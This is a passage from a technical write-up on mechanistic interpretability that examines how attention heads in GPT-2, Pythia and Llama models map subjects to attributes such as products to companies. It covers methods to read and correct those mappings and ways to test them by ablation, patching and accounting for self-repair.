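The larger model may have other ways to reach these answers. Heads may supply the right company even when the pair isn't visible in their tables, perhaps because they read attributes that earlier layers added. MLPs at the last position may also contribute, as they did in a substantial minority of the queries that Geva and colleagues examined. Since the intervention affects only the last position, information about the subject can also get there through the words between the two.

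Accuracy may also hide some of the effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, notes that a model with near 100% accuracy can become much less confident without changing its answers. The probability that Llama-3.1 70B assigns to the right language might therefore have fallen considerably. Measuring that probability would show whether it did.

For some of the other relations, the damage was less specific. Removing the object-to-superclass heads in GPT-2 XL (those that would map "tiger" to "animal") lowered accuracy on that relation from 0.71 to 0.32, but accuracy on the control relation also fell, from 0.71 to 0.41. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 124 random heads halved the model's accuracy on comparatives such as "bigger". Removing more than a tenth of a model's heads can be expected to cause some general damage.

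### How fair are the controls?

The random heads came from any layer, whereas the heads that MAPS identifies are mostly in the middle and upper layers. If these layers matter more for factual questions in general, depth could explain part of the difference between the two groups. A fairer control would take random heads from the same layers.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on how much this matters. Huang selected the five heads whose removal did the most damage on a simple copying task in the smallest GPT-2, then tested them on new examples. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, so matching the layers made little difference there.

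The choice of control made a large difference in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which examined how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens when the block is repeated. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, removing a group of 443 heads eliminated 97.1% of this improvement. Removing the same number of heads from the rest of the model eliminated 2.9%, but removing a control group drawn from the same layers eliminated 90.5%. The second control isn't a clean comparison, because the original group was so large that half of the control heads (222) also belonged to it. A group can therefore be too large for a good control to exist. Most of the groups that Elhelo and Geva removed are much smaller, so a control from the same layers should usually be feasible.

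The experiment also used the same pairs to choose the heads and to test the model. This is less of a problem than choosing heads by their effect on the test results, because the choice depended only on the weights. Still, we don't know whether removing the same 75 heads would prevent Pythia 12B from naming the capitals of countries that weren't in the list. Huang recommends choosing heads on one half of the data and testing them on the other.

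Huang's results also leave it uncertain whether the five heads' effect is specific to copying. Relative to random heads, they had a somewhat larger effect on copying than on arithmetic, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). The country-to-capital results are much clearer. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of MAPS or a critique that tests it directly.

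### What removing many heads can show about one mapping

The ablations are evidence about groups of heads. The experiment counts a head as relevant if its table contains even one of the relation's pairs, so it also removes heads that score below the 15% threshold. In Pythia 12B, only 31 heads pass the threshold for country to capital, so at least 44 of the 75 removed heads scored below it. In Llama-3.1 70B, only three of the 59 heads removed for product to company pass.

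Setting a head's output to zero removes all of its mappings, along with anything it does that the table doesn't show. Suppose the model stops answering "Cairo" after losing 75 heads. The answer may have come from one head's mapping from Egypt to Cairo, from several small contributions, from a head that promotes capital cities in general, or from one that copies a name already in the vector for "Egypt". The drop in accuracy would look the same in each case.

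*Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular value decomposition to split heads into separate directions. It reports that a single head has different directions for distinguishing meanings, marking which entity is prominent and starting a sequence. Removing such a head removes all three, so the effect can't be attributed to any one of them.

Studying smaller groups of heads helps to some extent. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used English questions to identify the five most important heads for each relation. It did this by activation patching, which replaces a head's output in one run with its output from another and checks the effect on the answer. Removing these heads significantly lowered accuracy on questions in other languages that the model had answered correctly before. This suggests that a few heads can matter a great deal for a relation, although the method finds them by running the model,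 not by reading their weights.

Even a test with one head would not isolate one mapping, because all entries in a token table depend on the same few dimensions. The ablations make it more plausible that the model uses country-to-capital mappings as a group. They provide almost no evidence about whether it uses a particular entry, and for product to company in Llama-3.1 they don't establish that the group matters.

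### Describing heads without a list of relations

The relation score can find only what a researcher thought to look for. Elhelo and Geva therefore also tried to discover what each head does from its table alone. Instead of taking the highest entries in the whole table, which favour tokens with long vectors and may all come from a few rows, they looked for the tokens to which the head responds most strongly for their length:

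saliency of s = |e_s W_VO| / |e_s|

where e_s is the embedding of token s. For each head, they took the 30 tokens with the highest saliency and the top five tokens in each of their rows. They then asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to describe any pattern or to report that there was none. The choice of tokens makes a big difference. In GPT-2 XL, the pairs selected this way had almost nothing in common with the highest entries in the same head's table.

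GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last layers. The patterns include operations that a fixed list of 20 relations would have missed. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another completes fragments of words, such as "inhib" to "inhibition". A third pairs historical names with years, including "Roosevelt" with 1943 and 1941.

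Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads. In 80% of cases, they judged that GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the remaining cases, or about 17% of the whole sample, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is representative, the share of heads with a pattern that people can recognise is closer to 47% than to 62%.

When a pattern was visible, GPT-4o described it 95% of the time, and the students rated fewer than 2% of these descriptions as poor. But they judged the descriptions against the lists of tokens, not against the heads' behaviour in text.

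Short lists of tokens may also give an incomplete picture of what a head writes. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier methods that label weights with their nearest tokens. They apply singular value decomposition to the value-output matrices in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. A direction that stands for a red apple, for instance, might be closest to "apple" or to "red", so a list of nearest concepts could miss the combination. They instead describe each direction as a weighted sum of several concepts. They didn't test MAPS, and CLIP isn't a language model, but a token table could have the same problem.

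Cho and colleagues applied a stricter test to descriptions of the three strongest singular directions in every head of Llama 3.2-1B, a smaller model from the same family. They used each description to predict which pieces of text would activate the direction, then checked the predictions against the pieces that did. A similar test for MAPS would use a head's description to predict what the head writes on new text, which is much harder than describing a list already extracted from the head's weights.

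## Can the reading be corrected for context?

The token table uses a token's raw embedding as the head's input, but in a running model the input is a vector that earlier layers have changed. Researchers have tried several substitutes for the raw embedding. The simplest requires no text, while the most accurate describe the head only on texts run through the model.

### Passing the embeddings through the first MLP

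The later layers of the smallest GPT-2 barely use the raw embedding. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) ran this model on 3,000 web documents and subtracted each token's embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP. The average prediction loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The paper therefore treats the output of the first MLP as the model's "effective embedding".

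The likely reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The path that bypasses every layer then gives the scores E Eᵀ, which are symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". Each token also gets a high score for following itself. If the first MLP writes a second vector for each token, later layers can use that vector and avoid both problems.

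The correction replaces E with this second set of vectors:

M_F = F(E) W_VO U

where F normalises each embedding and applies the first MLP to it. F(E) has the same shape as E, so the table still has a low rank and can stay in factored form. In the largest GPT-2, F takes about 20 million multiplications per token, and the result works for the heads in every layer but the first, which comes before the first MLP.

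The correction fixes only a small part of the problem. A head in the 37th layer receives the outputs of 36 MLPs, and the correction supplies only the first. In GPT-2, even that output is approximate, because the first MLP also receives the position vector and the output of the first attention layer. In Pythia, F(E) is exactly what the first MLP outputs for a token in any text, because the attention and the MLP of a layer receive the same input and the embeddings contain no position vector.

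### Three kinds of head read this way

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They swapped parts of the model's activity between sentences and found the three name-copying and two name-suppressing heads that Elhelo and Geva later used to check their relation scores.

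Wang and colleagues tested whether the three heads copy names in general by taking the vectors at names after the first MLP and multiplying them by W_VO and U. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of W_VO, the rate was 98% for the suppressing heads and 12% for an average head. The vectors came from real sentences, so they contained a little context from the first attention layer.

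One of the two suppressing heads is head 7 in layer 10. McDougall and colleagues computed F(E) W_VO U for this head and looked at the diagonal, which pairs each token with itself. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token was among the ten that the head suppresses most when reading it. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of" and "the". In web text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

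This is good evidence for the corrected table because it covers the whole vocabulary rather than a hand-picked list. McDougall and colleagues also kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the attended token's own logit. This preserved 81.1% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, so the diagonal describes most of what this head does.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used the same correction to find heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one. They tested eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. A head passes for "Monday" if it scores "Tuesday" higher than any other day, and counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens. They found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2.

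A head that always favours the same tokens can't pass this test, because every token in a sequence has a different successor. The test is stricter than the relation score in this respect but more lenient in another, because the successor only has to score higher than tokens of the same kind and may still rank far down the full row.

In Pythia-1.4B, the best successor head scores eight times as high as the runner-up. On all 64 prompts that continue a numbered list, this head directly raised the correct token's logit more than any other head did. But in a random sample of text, succession accounted for only 38.2% of the head's contribution to better predictions. It also helps to complete acronyms, which a table limited to sequences would not show.

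### Does the first MLP always help?

None of these figures is reported alongside a score for raw embeddings, so they show that the corrected tables work but not how much the correction adds. For Llama-3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva got better results without the first MLP, but they give no figures or explanation. Separate embedding and unembedding matrices can't be the whole reason, because Pythia has them too and they kept the correction for that model.

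Perhaps replacing E with F(E) discards something that later heads in this Llama model still use. The head reads the sum of the two vectors, so one could add the tables instead:

(E + F(E)) W_VO U = E W_VO U + F(E) W_VO U

With an unfamiliar model, it makes sense to compute both terms and check which one better matches the head's actual output on a few texts.

The correction also makes it harder to tell where an association comes from. If the first MLP adds "Cairo" to the vector for "Egypt", a head that copies any city it finds will look like a country-to-capital head. Gould and colleagues checked for this problem by decoding the vectors after the first MLP without using the successor head. The correct successor was the top result in less than 1% of cases, so the head does the incrementing. Typical results were ordinary continuations, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".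 The same check would be useful for capitals and companies.

### Learning a linear map between layers

A learned map tries to summarise all the layers below a head in a single matrix. One runs the model on a large amount of text and collects pairs of vectors, each consisting of a token's embedding and the vector at the same position in layer ℓ. One then fits a matrix B and a constant vector c that predict the second vector from the first as closely as possible. The corrected table is

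(E B + c) W_VO U

This includes the average effect of all the earlier layers, but it requires text and a separate fit for each layer. For the largest GPT-2, B has about 2.6 million entries. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2024) proposed linear maps between layers as a way to skip part of a transformer's computation. Elhelo and Geva suggest that such maps could improve their readings of early layers, but leave this to future work.

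The tuned lens applies a learned map on the output side. Each layer has its own map, which converts residual-stream vectors into a form the unembedding can decode. Applied to a head, this gives E W_VO C U, where C is the map for the head's layer. Including C adds an estimate of what later layers usually do with the head's output, while the token table gives only the head's direct contribution to the logits.

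A map on the input side can add associations that the head doesn't contain. For example, a toy head that only copies could have a W_VO with the two 3s from the earlier example and zeros everywhere else. As before, the embedding of iPod is (1, 0, 0, 0), and Apple's embedding and unembedding are both (0, 0, 1, 0). The head's own table gives iPod and Apple a score of 0.

Suppose the layers below usually add twice Apple's vector to iPod's, and the learned map reproduces this by turning (1, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 2, 0). The corrected table then gives iPod and Apple a score of 6. This score correctly predicts what the head writes, but the link between iPod and Apple comes from the map, since E B U gives the pair a score of 2 even without the head.

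A linear map also gives each token the same vector in every text, so it can't correct the reading for names such as "Joe Montana", whose meaning depends on several tokens.

Gould and colleagues trained a matrix to turn the output of the first MLP into a vector that the unembedding decodes as the original token. The matrix succeeded for 97.4% of 1,000 held-out tokens, so a learned linear map can translate very well between these two sets of coordinates.

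Their next experiment shows why accurate decoding isn't enough. They trained two more matrices to separate a token's place in its sequence from the kind of sequence. They could then combine the place "second" from one token with the kind "month" from another, which should give "February". On unseen pairs, the combined vector always decoded to the right token, but when they passed these vectors through the successor head, the right successor ranked first in only 90% of cases.

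For places taken from Roman numerals, which were not in the training data, the figure was 12.5%. Yet the vectors decoded correctly for nine of the 12 numerals, all except I, V and X. Gould and colleagues suggest that the head responds to some components that the decoding ignores. Tests of a learned map should therefore check what the head writes in response to it, as well as how closely it reproduces a vector.

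### Using the subject's actual vector

The most direct correction is to run the model on a text that mentions the subject and record the vector x_s at the subject's last token when it reaches the head's layer. The scores are then

x_s W_VO U

This includes everything earlier layers have added, and it gives a multi-token name such as "iPod Classic" its own row. Also recording σ makes the scaling correct.

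But the corrected reading depends on the texts someone has run through the model, not on the weights alone. The scores for the same subject may change if different words come before it. The correction still takes little compute when the subject opens the text, because a single run covers every question about that subject.

As with the enriched Walkman vector, the scores also don't show whether the head used an association of its own or copied a name that earlier layers had added.

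### Finding texts that produce the same output

The vocabulary can describe a vector only through single tokens. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, look instead for other texts that make the head write nearly the same vector. If z is the head's output on one text, they want the set of all texts x for which

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the head's output on text x, D measures distance, and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. These texts all share the information that z contains, and they differ in information that the head has left out.

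There are too many possible texts to try, so Huang and colleagues train a second language model, called the decoder, to generate texts from a recorded vector. They run each generated text through the original model and keep it only if its vector is close enough to the recorded one, so every text they keep is a real match. The decoder could still miss whole groups of matching texts, which would make the vector seem more specific than it is.

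One of their examples is a small model trained to count how often a letter occurs. Before the second attention layer, the texts that matched a vector had the same letter and the same count. After the attention head moved the information to the last position, the matching texts still had the same count, but often a different letter. The same comparison could distinguish two kinds of head in factual recall. If a head extracts only the maker of the iPod, the matching texts should include some about other Apple products, whereas if it passes on the subject's identity, nearly all of them should be about the iPod.

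Huang and colleagues also applied the method to the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as involved in choosing between two names. For 23 of them, the information they found agreed with the earlier interpretation. The other three had also been difficult for the earlier methods.

Huang and colleagues then tried the method on a small set of upper-layer heads that are important for factual recall in the largest GPT-2. The matching texts could express high-level knowledge about the subject, and sometimes indicated that the model would fail to recall the fact. This suggests such heads can carry more than the subject's name. They call these results preliminary and don't claim to explain the whole computation. The method can't show whether the knowledge came from the head's own weights or from earlier layers.

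InversionView needs much more data than the other corrections discussed so far, because it requires a decoder trained on relevant texts. For factual recall, this decoder was based on GPT-2 medium. The method also requires a judgement about ε, which Huang and colleagues adjusted in their three main case studies until the matching texts shared a coherent concept. This could make a vector's content look more coherent than it is.

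### Replacing tokens with directions

A table doesn't have to use tokens. One can choose any set of directions that a head might read and any set that it might write, and compute

P W_VO Qᵀ

where each row of P is a direction on the input side and each row of Q is a direction on the output side. The token table is the special case with P = E and Q = Uᵀ. Other directions could represent things that have no token, such as "Beats Music" or "a football player".

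Cho and colleagues take their directions from the singular value decomposition of each head's matrices. If P contains the directions that a head reads and Q the directions that it writes, the table has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The size of what the head writes then depends only on how strongly its input points along the reading directions:

|x W_VO|² = Σ_k σ_k² (x · l_k)²

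Cho and colleagues found that more informative words, such as famous names, tend to have larger components along the reading directions l_k with the largest singular values σ_k. Heads may therefore write more when they read a specific subject than when they read a pronoun.

The directions come from the weights alone, but labeling them involves running the model on text. In Llama 3.2-1B, one of the two strongest reading directions of head 25 in layer 11 has a label about Christmas, and the other has a label about Halloween and pumpkin spice. Both topics are broader than a single token could express. The same head's query and key directions include one pair for holidays and another for places, so no single name would describe the head well.

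However, Cho and colleagues label what the value-output matrix reads, not what it writes. A label such as "Christmas" therefore doesn't map a subject to an attribute, and their main experiments don't test factual pairs. They also warn that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. To check that the directions matter, they removed one pair of query and key directions from the Halloween head, which changed where the head attended. This supports their reading of the attention weights but isn't evidence about the value-output matrix.

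Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use the model's behaviour to find the directions. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into parts that each read one direction and write one direction. Singular value decomposition does this too, but their method can use more parts than the rank of the matrix. They train the parts so that only a few are needed on any given text, and so that the model's output stays nearly the same when an adversarial procedure chooses which unneeded parts to remove.

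In the attention layers, the resulting parts typically span several heads, which is a problem for any reading that treats one head as the natural unit. If several heads each contain a piece of the same mapping, the right attribute may not reach the top ten in any of their tables. The paper's case studies cover gendered pronouns and closing brackets, not facts about named subjects, so they don't show whether mappings such as iPod to Apple are spread across heads.

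Bushnaq and colleagues also compare value-output circuits with a data-weighted cosine similarity. The purpose of such a weighting is easy to see in its simplest form:

similarity of A and B = tr(Aᵀ C B) / √(tr(Aᵀ C A) tr(Bᵀ C B))

Here A and B are two value-output matrices, C is the average of xᵀx over the vectors x that the heads read in real text, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Directions that never occur in the data have no effect on the result. The unweighted version replaces C with the identity matrix, so every direction counts equally.

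The original toy head and a copy without the two 3s have an unweighted similarity of 0.44. If both heads read only the raw embeddings of iPod and Walkman, they produce the same output, and their weighted similarity is 1. The weighted similarity falls if the data also include vectors with components along axes 3 and 4. A weighted comparison is therefore more relevant to the model's behaviour, but its result may change with the text.

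### Accuracy and independence from text

The more accurate corrections use more information about the inputs, which limits what they cover. A learned map depends on the text used to fit it, and x_s describes one subject in one text. The tables built from E or F(E) have a row for every token, including tokens a researcher would never think to test, so they are still the better starting point for searching a model for unknown mappings.

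For a particular fact, combining the two readings is more useful than choosing between them. One can compute the share of the score from x_s that comes from the table entry for the subject's last token, using the same normalising scale for both. For Walkman and Sony in the earlier toy example, this is 0.5 out of 6.5, or 8%. Reporting this share for each mapping would show how much of the head's response the static reading explains. A pair such as iPod and Apple is much more convincing if the share is 80% than if it is 8%.

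## How can one test whether a mapping is used when the model answers?

The pair "iPod" and "Apple" in head (37, 3) of GPT-2 XL is a good test case. Suppose the model completes "The iPod Classic is made by" with "Apple". We want to test the claim that it does so partly because this head reads the embedding of "iPod" and raises the score of "Apple". Each part of this claim can fail separately, so it makes sense to start with tests on the weights, which take little compute, and to change the model only at the end. The example numbers below come from the toy head or are invented.

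The query begins with "The" so that the subject isn't at the first position, where interventions do damage regardless of the token. Software often numbers layers and heads from 0, so one should first reproduce the published "iPod" row to check that it is the right head.

### Is the pair specific to the iPod?

The lookup selected this head because "Apple" is in the top ten of its "iPod" row, so that match isn't independent evidence. A better check uses two products and two makers:

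D = [M(iPod, Apple) − M(iPod, Sony)] − [M(Walkman, Apple) − M(Walkman, Sony)]

For the toy head, this is (2 − 0) − (0 − 0.5) = 2.5. It would be zero for a head that treated both products alike.

The result may depend on the choice of Sony and the Walkman, so a shuffle over more products is safer. With eight products from eight different companies, there are 40,320 ways to assign the companies to the products. One adds up the eight table entries for each assignment and counts how many totals are at least as high as the true assignment's. If more than about 5% are, the head doesn't reliably distinguish the products. Even if the head passes this test, it counts against the mapping if several products from other companies score as high with "Apple" as the iPod does.

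Running the same comparison on the other 1,199 heads shows whether head (37, 3) is unusual. If dozens of heads have an equally strong and specific entry, the mapping may be real, but the model probably doesn't depend on this copy of it. Head (35, 19) is worth including because Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, selected it as the head to adjust in GPT-2 XL to control whether the model gives memorised capitals.

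### Does the head attend to the subject?

The next step is to run the query and record how much attention the head at "by" gives to each position. If "iPod" gets almost none, that is evidence against the head using the mapping. Most of the attention may instead go to "Classic", where the head can use the mapping only if an earlier head has copied the embedding of "iPod" there. The remaining tests should therefore cover both positions.

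Asking a different question about the same subject gives a useful comparison. If the head attends to "iPod" as much in "The iPod Classic was released in" as it does in a prompt about the maker, it may raise the score of "Apple" whenever an iPod is mentioned. The model could still use the mapping to name the maker, but something else would have to keep it from answering "Apple" when asked about the release.

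High attention is only weak evidence that the model uses the mapping. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, point out that many heads attend heavily to the first token, which obscures the weights on other tokens. They looked for heads that help a model answer from a document in the prompt. Removing 20 heads chosen by their estimated contribution to the answer harmed the model's performance about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights.

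### How much does the subject's position add to "Apple"?

Direct logit attribution can be applied to one attended position at a time. The direct contribution of position s to the logit of attribute a is

A_Ns x_s W_VO u_a / σ

where x_s is the vector at s, normalised as the head reads it, u_a is the column of U for the attribute and σ is the scale of the final normalisation.

Apart from biases, the contributions of all positions add up to the direct contribution of the head. Comparing "Apple" with rival companies removes any increase that all of them share. An invented result might look like this:

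| Position | Attention | Added to "Apple" | Added to "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.35 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| iPod | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Classic | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| is, made, by | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The head raises "Apple" by 0.9 more than "Microsoft", with 0.5 of the difference coming from "iPod" and 0.4 from "Classic". The mapping would fail this test if the subject's positions raised rival companies as much as "Apple", or if the difference came from other words.

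The position matters because a head can help the model give the right answer without reading the subject. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false answer in 96% of cases. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 accounted for about 70% of the direct contributions from heads that favoured the true answer. Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false answer by 5 raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%, and removing both heads lowered it from 4.13% to 0.65%.

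Both heads attend mainly to "Google" and make the true answer more likely by lowering the score of the false one, so these results don't show that the heads map the iPhone to Apple. The relevant table entry would be the one that pairs "Google" with itself, as in the copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues found in the first of these heads. The experiment by Ortu and colleagues therefore tests one attention weight in each of two heads, but no mapping from a subject to an attribute. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share of true answers from 30% to 50%.

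In some newer models, a direct contribution is less certain to survive to the end. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of different layers across about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers' outputs. They didn't find this in GPT-2 or Phi, so a direct contribution is easier to interpret in GPT-2 XL than in Llama-3.1.

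### Does the score come from the embedding?

A large contribution from "iPod" may have little to do with the token table. One can check by splitting x_s into the embedding and the parts added by the first MLP, the later MLPs and the attention layers, then computing each part's contribution with the same attention weight and scales. A result like the one for the enriched Walkman, where the embedding supplied only 0.5 of the 6.5, would be evidence against the model using the mapping.

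Reporting the amounts is safer than reporting only the share, because the parts can cancel. If the embedding adds 5 and later layers subtract 4, the embedding's share is 500%, which is correct but hard to interpret. The split should also cover the rival companies, in case the embedding raises all of them equally.

To check whether the head is copying a company name that is already in the vector, one can remove the part of x_s that points along the embedding v of the attribute:

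x_s − (x_s · v / |v|²) v

In the toy model with tied embeddings, this lowers Sony's score for the enriched Walkman from 6.5 to 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, the name might also be present in another form, so it is worth repeating the calculation with the vector that the first MLP produces for "Apple". If the score stays high after both removals, the head probably responds to something else that earlier layers added, such as the information that the iPod is a music player.

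### Does the answer depend on what the head writes?

All the measurements so far come from an ordinary run of the model. To find out whether the answer depends on the head, one has to change something and see what happens. The usual method is ablation, which comes in three common forms:

- Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. It is easy to do, but it also removes any constant part of the output that later layers may expect.
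- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts. It keeps the constant part and removes what is specific to this query.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different text. The replacement is a vector that the head really produces, but any single one may happen to favour or oppose "Apple".

The last problem requires averaging over several replacements. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) took them from 15 other prompts for each query. For the iPod, the replacements shouldn't come from texts about other Apple products, because the head might promote "Apple" there too.

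All three forms remove everything the head writes at the last position, while blocking attention to "iPod" is more selective. Geva and colleagues blocked attention by setting scores to minus infinity before the softmax, for all heads in a layer at once. One can do this for head (37, 3) alone, but the softmax then redistributes the missing attention. In the invented example, removing the 0.15 on "iPod" would multiply every other weight by 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so the head would write more from "Classic". Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this and removes exactly A_Ns x_s W_VO. If the score of "Apple" then hardly changes relative to its rivals, either the model doesn't need this contribution or later layers have compensated for its loss.

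Patching can test the content of the subject's vector while leaving the attention weights alone. One runs a second query about a Sony product whose name has the same number of tokens and records the vector x′_s at the matching position. In the original query, the value matrix of head (37, 3) then reads x′_s, while every other component still reads x_s. The head's output changes by

A_Ns (x′_s − x_s) W_VO

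If the head supplies the maker, the score for "Apple" should fall and the score for "Sony" should rise. To test the mapping itself, one can swap only the embeddings, so the head reads x_s − e_iPod + e_Walkman. If the full swap changes the scores but the embedding swap doesn't, the head is responding to information from earlier layers.

Kahardipraja and colleagues did something similar with the outputs of heads. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions, they selected 100 "parametric" heads per model, which contribute more when the model answers from memory than when it answers from a document in the prompt, and 100 "in-context" heads, which contribute more when it answers from the document. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the 20 strongest heads of the relevant kind lowered recall (a measure of whether the response contains the right answer) by 13.86%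 to 63.84%, depending on the dataset and the setting. Removing random heads had almost no effect.

They then recorded the parametric heads' outputs on an incomplete statement about one person, such as one about their birthplace, and inserted these outputs while the model answered a question about someone else. The response contained the first person's attribute in 35–44% of cases, on average 30.41 percentage points more often than with outputs from random heads. This is good evidence that the outputs of such heads can carry a particular attribute. It doesn't test a mapping in the weights, because the heads may have copied the attribute from a vector to which earlier layers had already added it.

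### What does scaling a whole head show?

A stronger intervention is to multiply a head's output by a constant. Yu and colleagues did this with 62,992 prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the country's capital. In Pythia-1.4B, they used direct logit attribution to choose a head that raises the logit of the memorised answer relative to the false one, head 7 in layer 15. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of false answers from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

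A negative multiplier makes the head push against whatever it normally promotes, which is more drastic than removing it, so the result does not necessarily mean that the model lost its memory of capitals when one head changed. The intervention also changed the form of the answers. The number that began with the same phrase as the false statement ("The capital of", the country, "is") rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of such answers gave the false capital. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model repeating the sentence in the prompt. Increasing the head's output had a much smaller effect, raising the share of memorised answers only to 50%.

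The tokens read from the head's singular vectors include many countries, cities and nationalities, which suggests a role in geography. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling on CounterFact, which covers many other kinds of fact, the model gave fewer memorised answers, but also fewer of the false answers from the prompt and more that were neither. They also found a head in layer 11 that has a similar effect on capitals although its weights are harder to read, so a head can matter for recall without having a readable list of tokens.

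This study tests a whole head rather than a particular mapping. Multiplying a head's value vectors by −0.7 multiplies every entry of its token table by −0.7 (ignoring biases), including the entry for Poland and Warsaw and entries unrelated to capitals. The test doesn't show which of these entries the model needed to produce its answer.

### Why can removing an important head have little effect?

When a component stops working as usual, later ones often compensate, which researchers call self-repair. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in the smallest GPT-2 are an early example. Measuring self-repair requires distinguishing two effects of an ablation. The direct effect is the change in a token's logit when everything else in the model stays the same, and the total effect is the change when later layers can respond.

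McGrath and colleagues compared the two in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They ablated one whole layer at a time, not single heads. Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more, and sometimes late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a model during training and had been suspected of causing this compensation.

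Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs for single heads and on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of the tested models showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete on average but varied a lot between tokens, and removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

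Some of this comes from the final normalisation, since removing a head often reduces the scale and so increases every remaining contribution. If S and S′ are the scales before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda show that when only the normalisation responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the logit for "Apple" is 20, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.4 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.11. The 2% change in scale offsets most of the head's direct effect.

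Measuring the difference between two logits largely avoids this. If the logit of "Sony" is 17 and the head contributes nothing to it, the same ablation raises that logit by 0.34. The lead of "Apple" over "Sony" then shrinks by 0.45, which is close to the direct effect of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate the contribution of normalisation at around 30%, but describe this once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the self-repair. The change in normalisation also depends on the type of ablation. On the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the normalisation scale shrank for all tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation fixed.

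Self-repair makes a null result ambiguous. If removing head (37, 3) leaves the answer unchanged, the head may contribute nothing, or it may normally contribute a lot but other components compensate when it is removed. Self-repair could also be one reason some of Elhelo and Geva's ablations had so little effect in Llama-3.1 70B.

One can tell the two apart by repeating the ablation while holding all later components and the normalisation at their original values. If "Apple" now loses part of its lead, the head contributes directly, and the difference between the two runs measures how much the rest of the model compensates. If there is still no drop, the head has no direct role in this answer. Path patching similarly lets a change reach the output only along chosen routes. Removing likely backup heads at the same time can also help, but the more heads one removes, the harder it is to attribute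 the effect to any one of them.

A large drop also needs careful interpretation, because ablation may put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. Rushing and Nanda warn that models can behave erratically in such states.

### Deleting only the mapping

To test the mapping separately from the rest of the head, one could change the weights so that only its entry in the token table disappears. The following edit is a proposal. Let e be the embedding of "iPod" (a row), and u the unembedding of "Apple" (a column). The edited matrix is

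W′ = W_VO − eᵀ (e W_VO u) uᵀ / (|e|² |u|²)

The middle factor, e W_VO u, is the table entry M(iPod, Apple), a single number. Multiplying W′ by e on the left and u on the right gives

e W′ u = e W_VO u − (e eᵀ)(e W_VO u)(uᵀ u) / (|e|² |u|²) = 0

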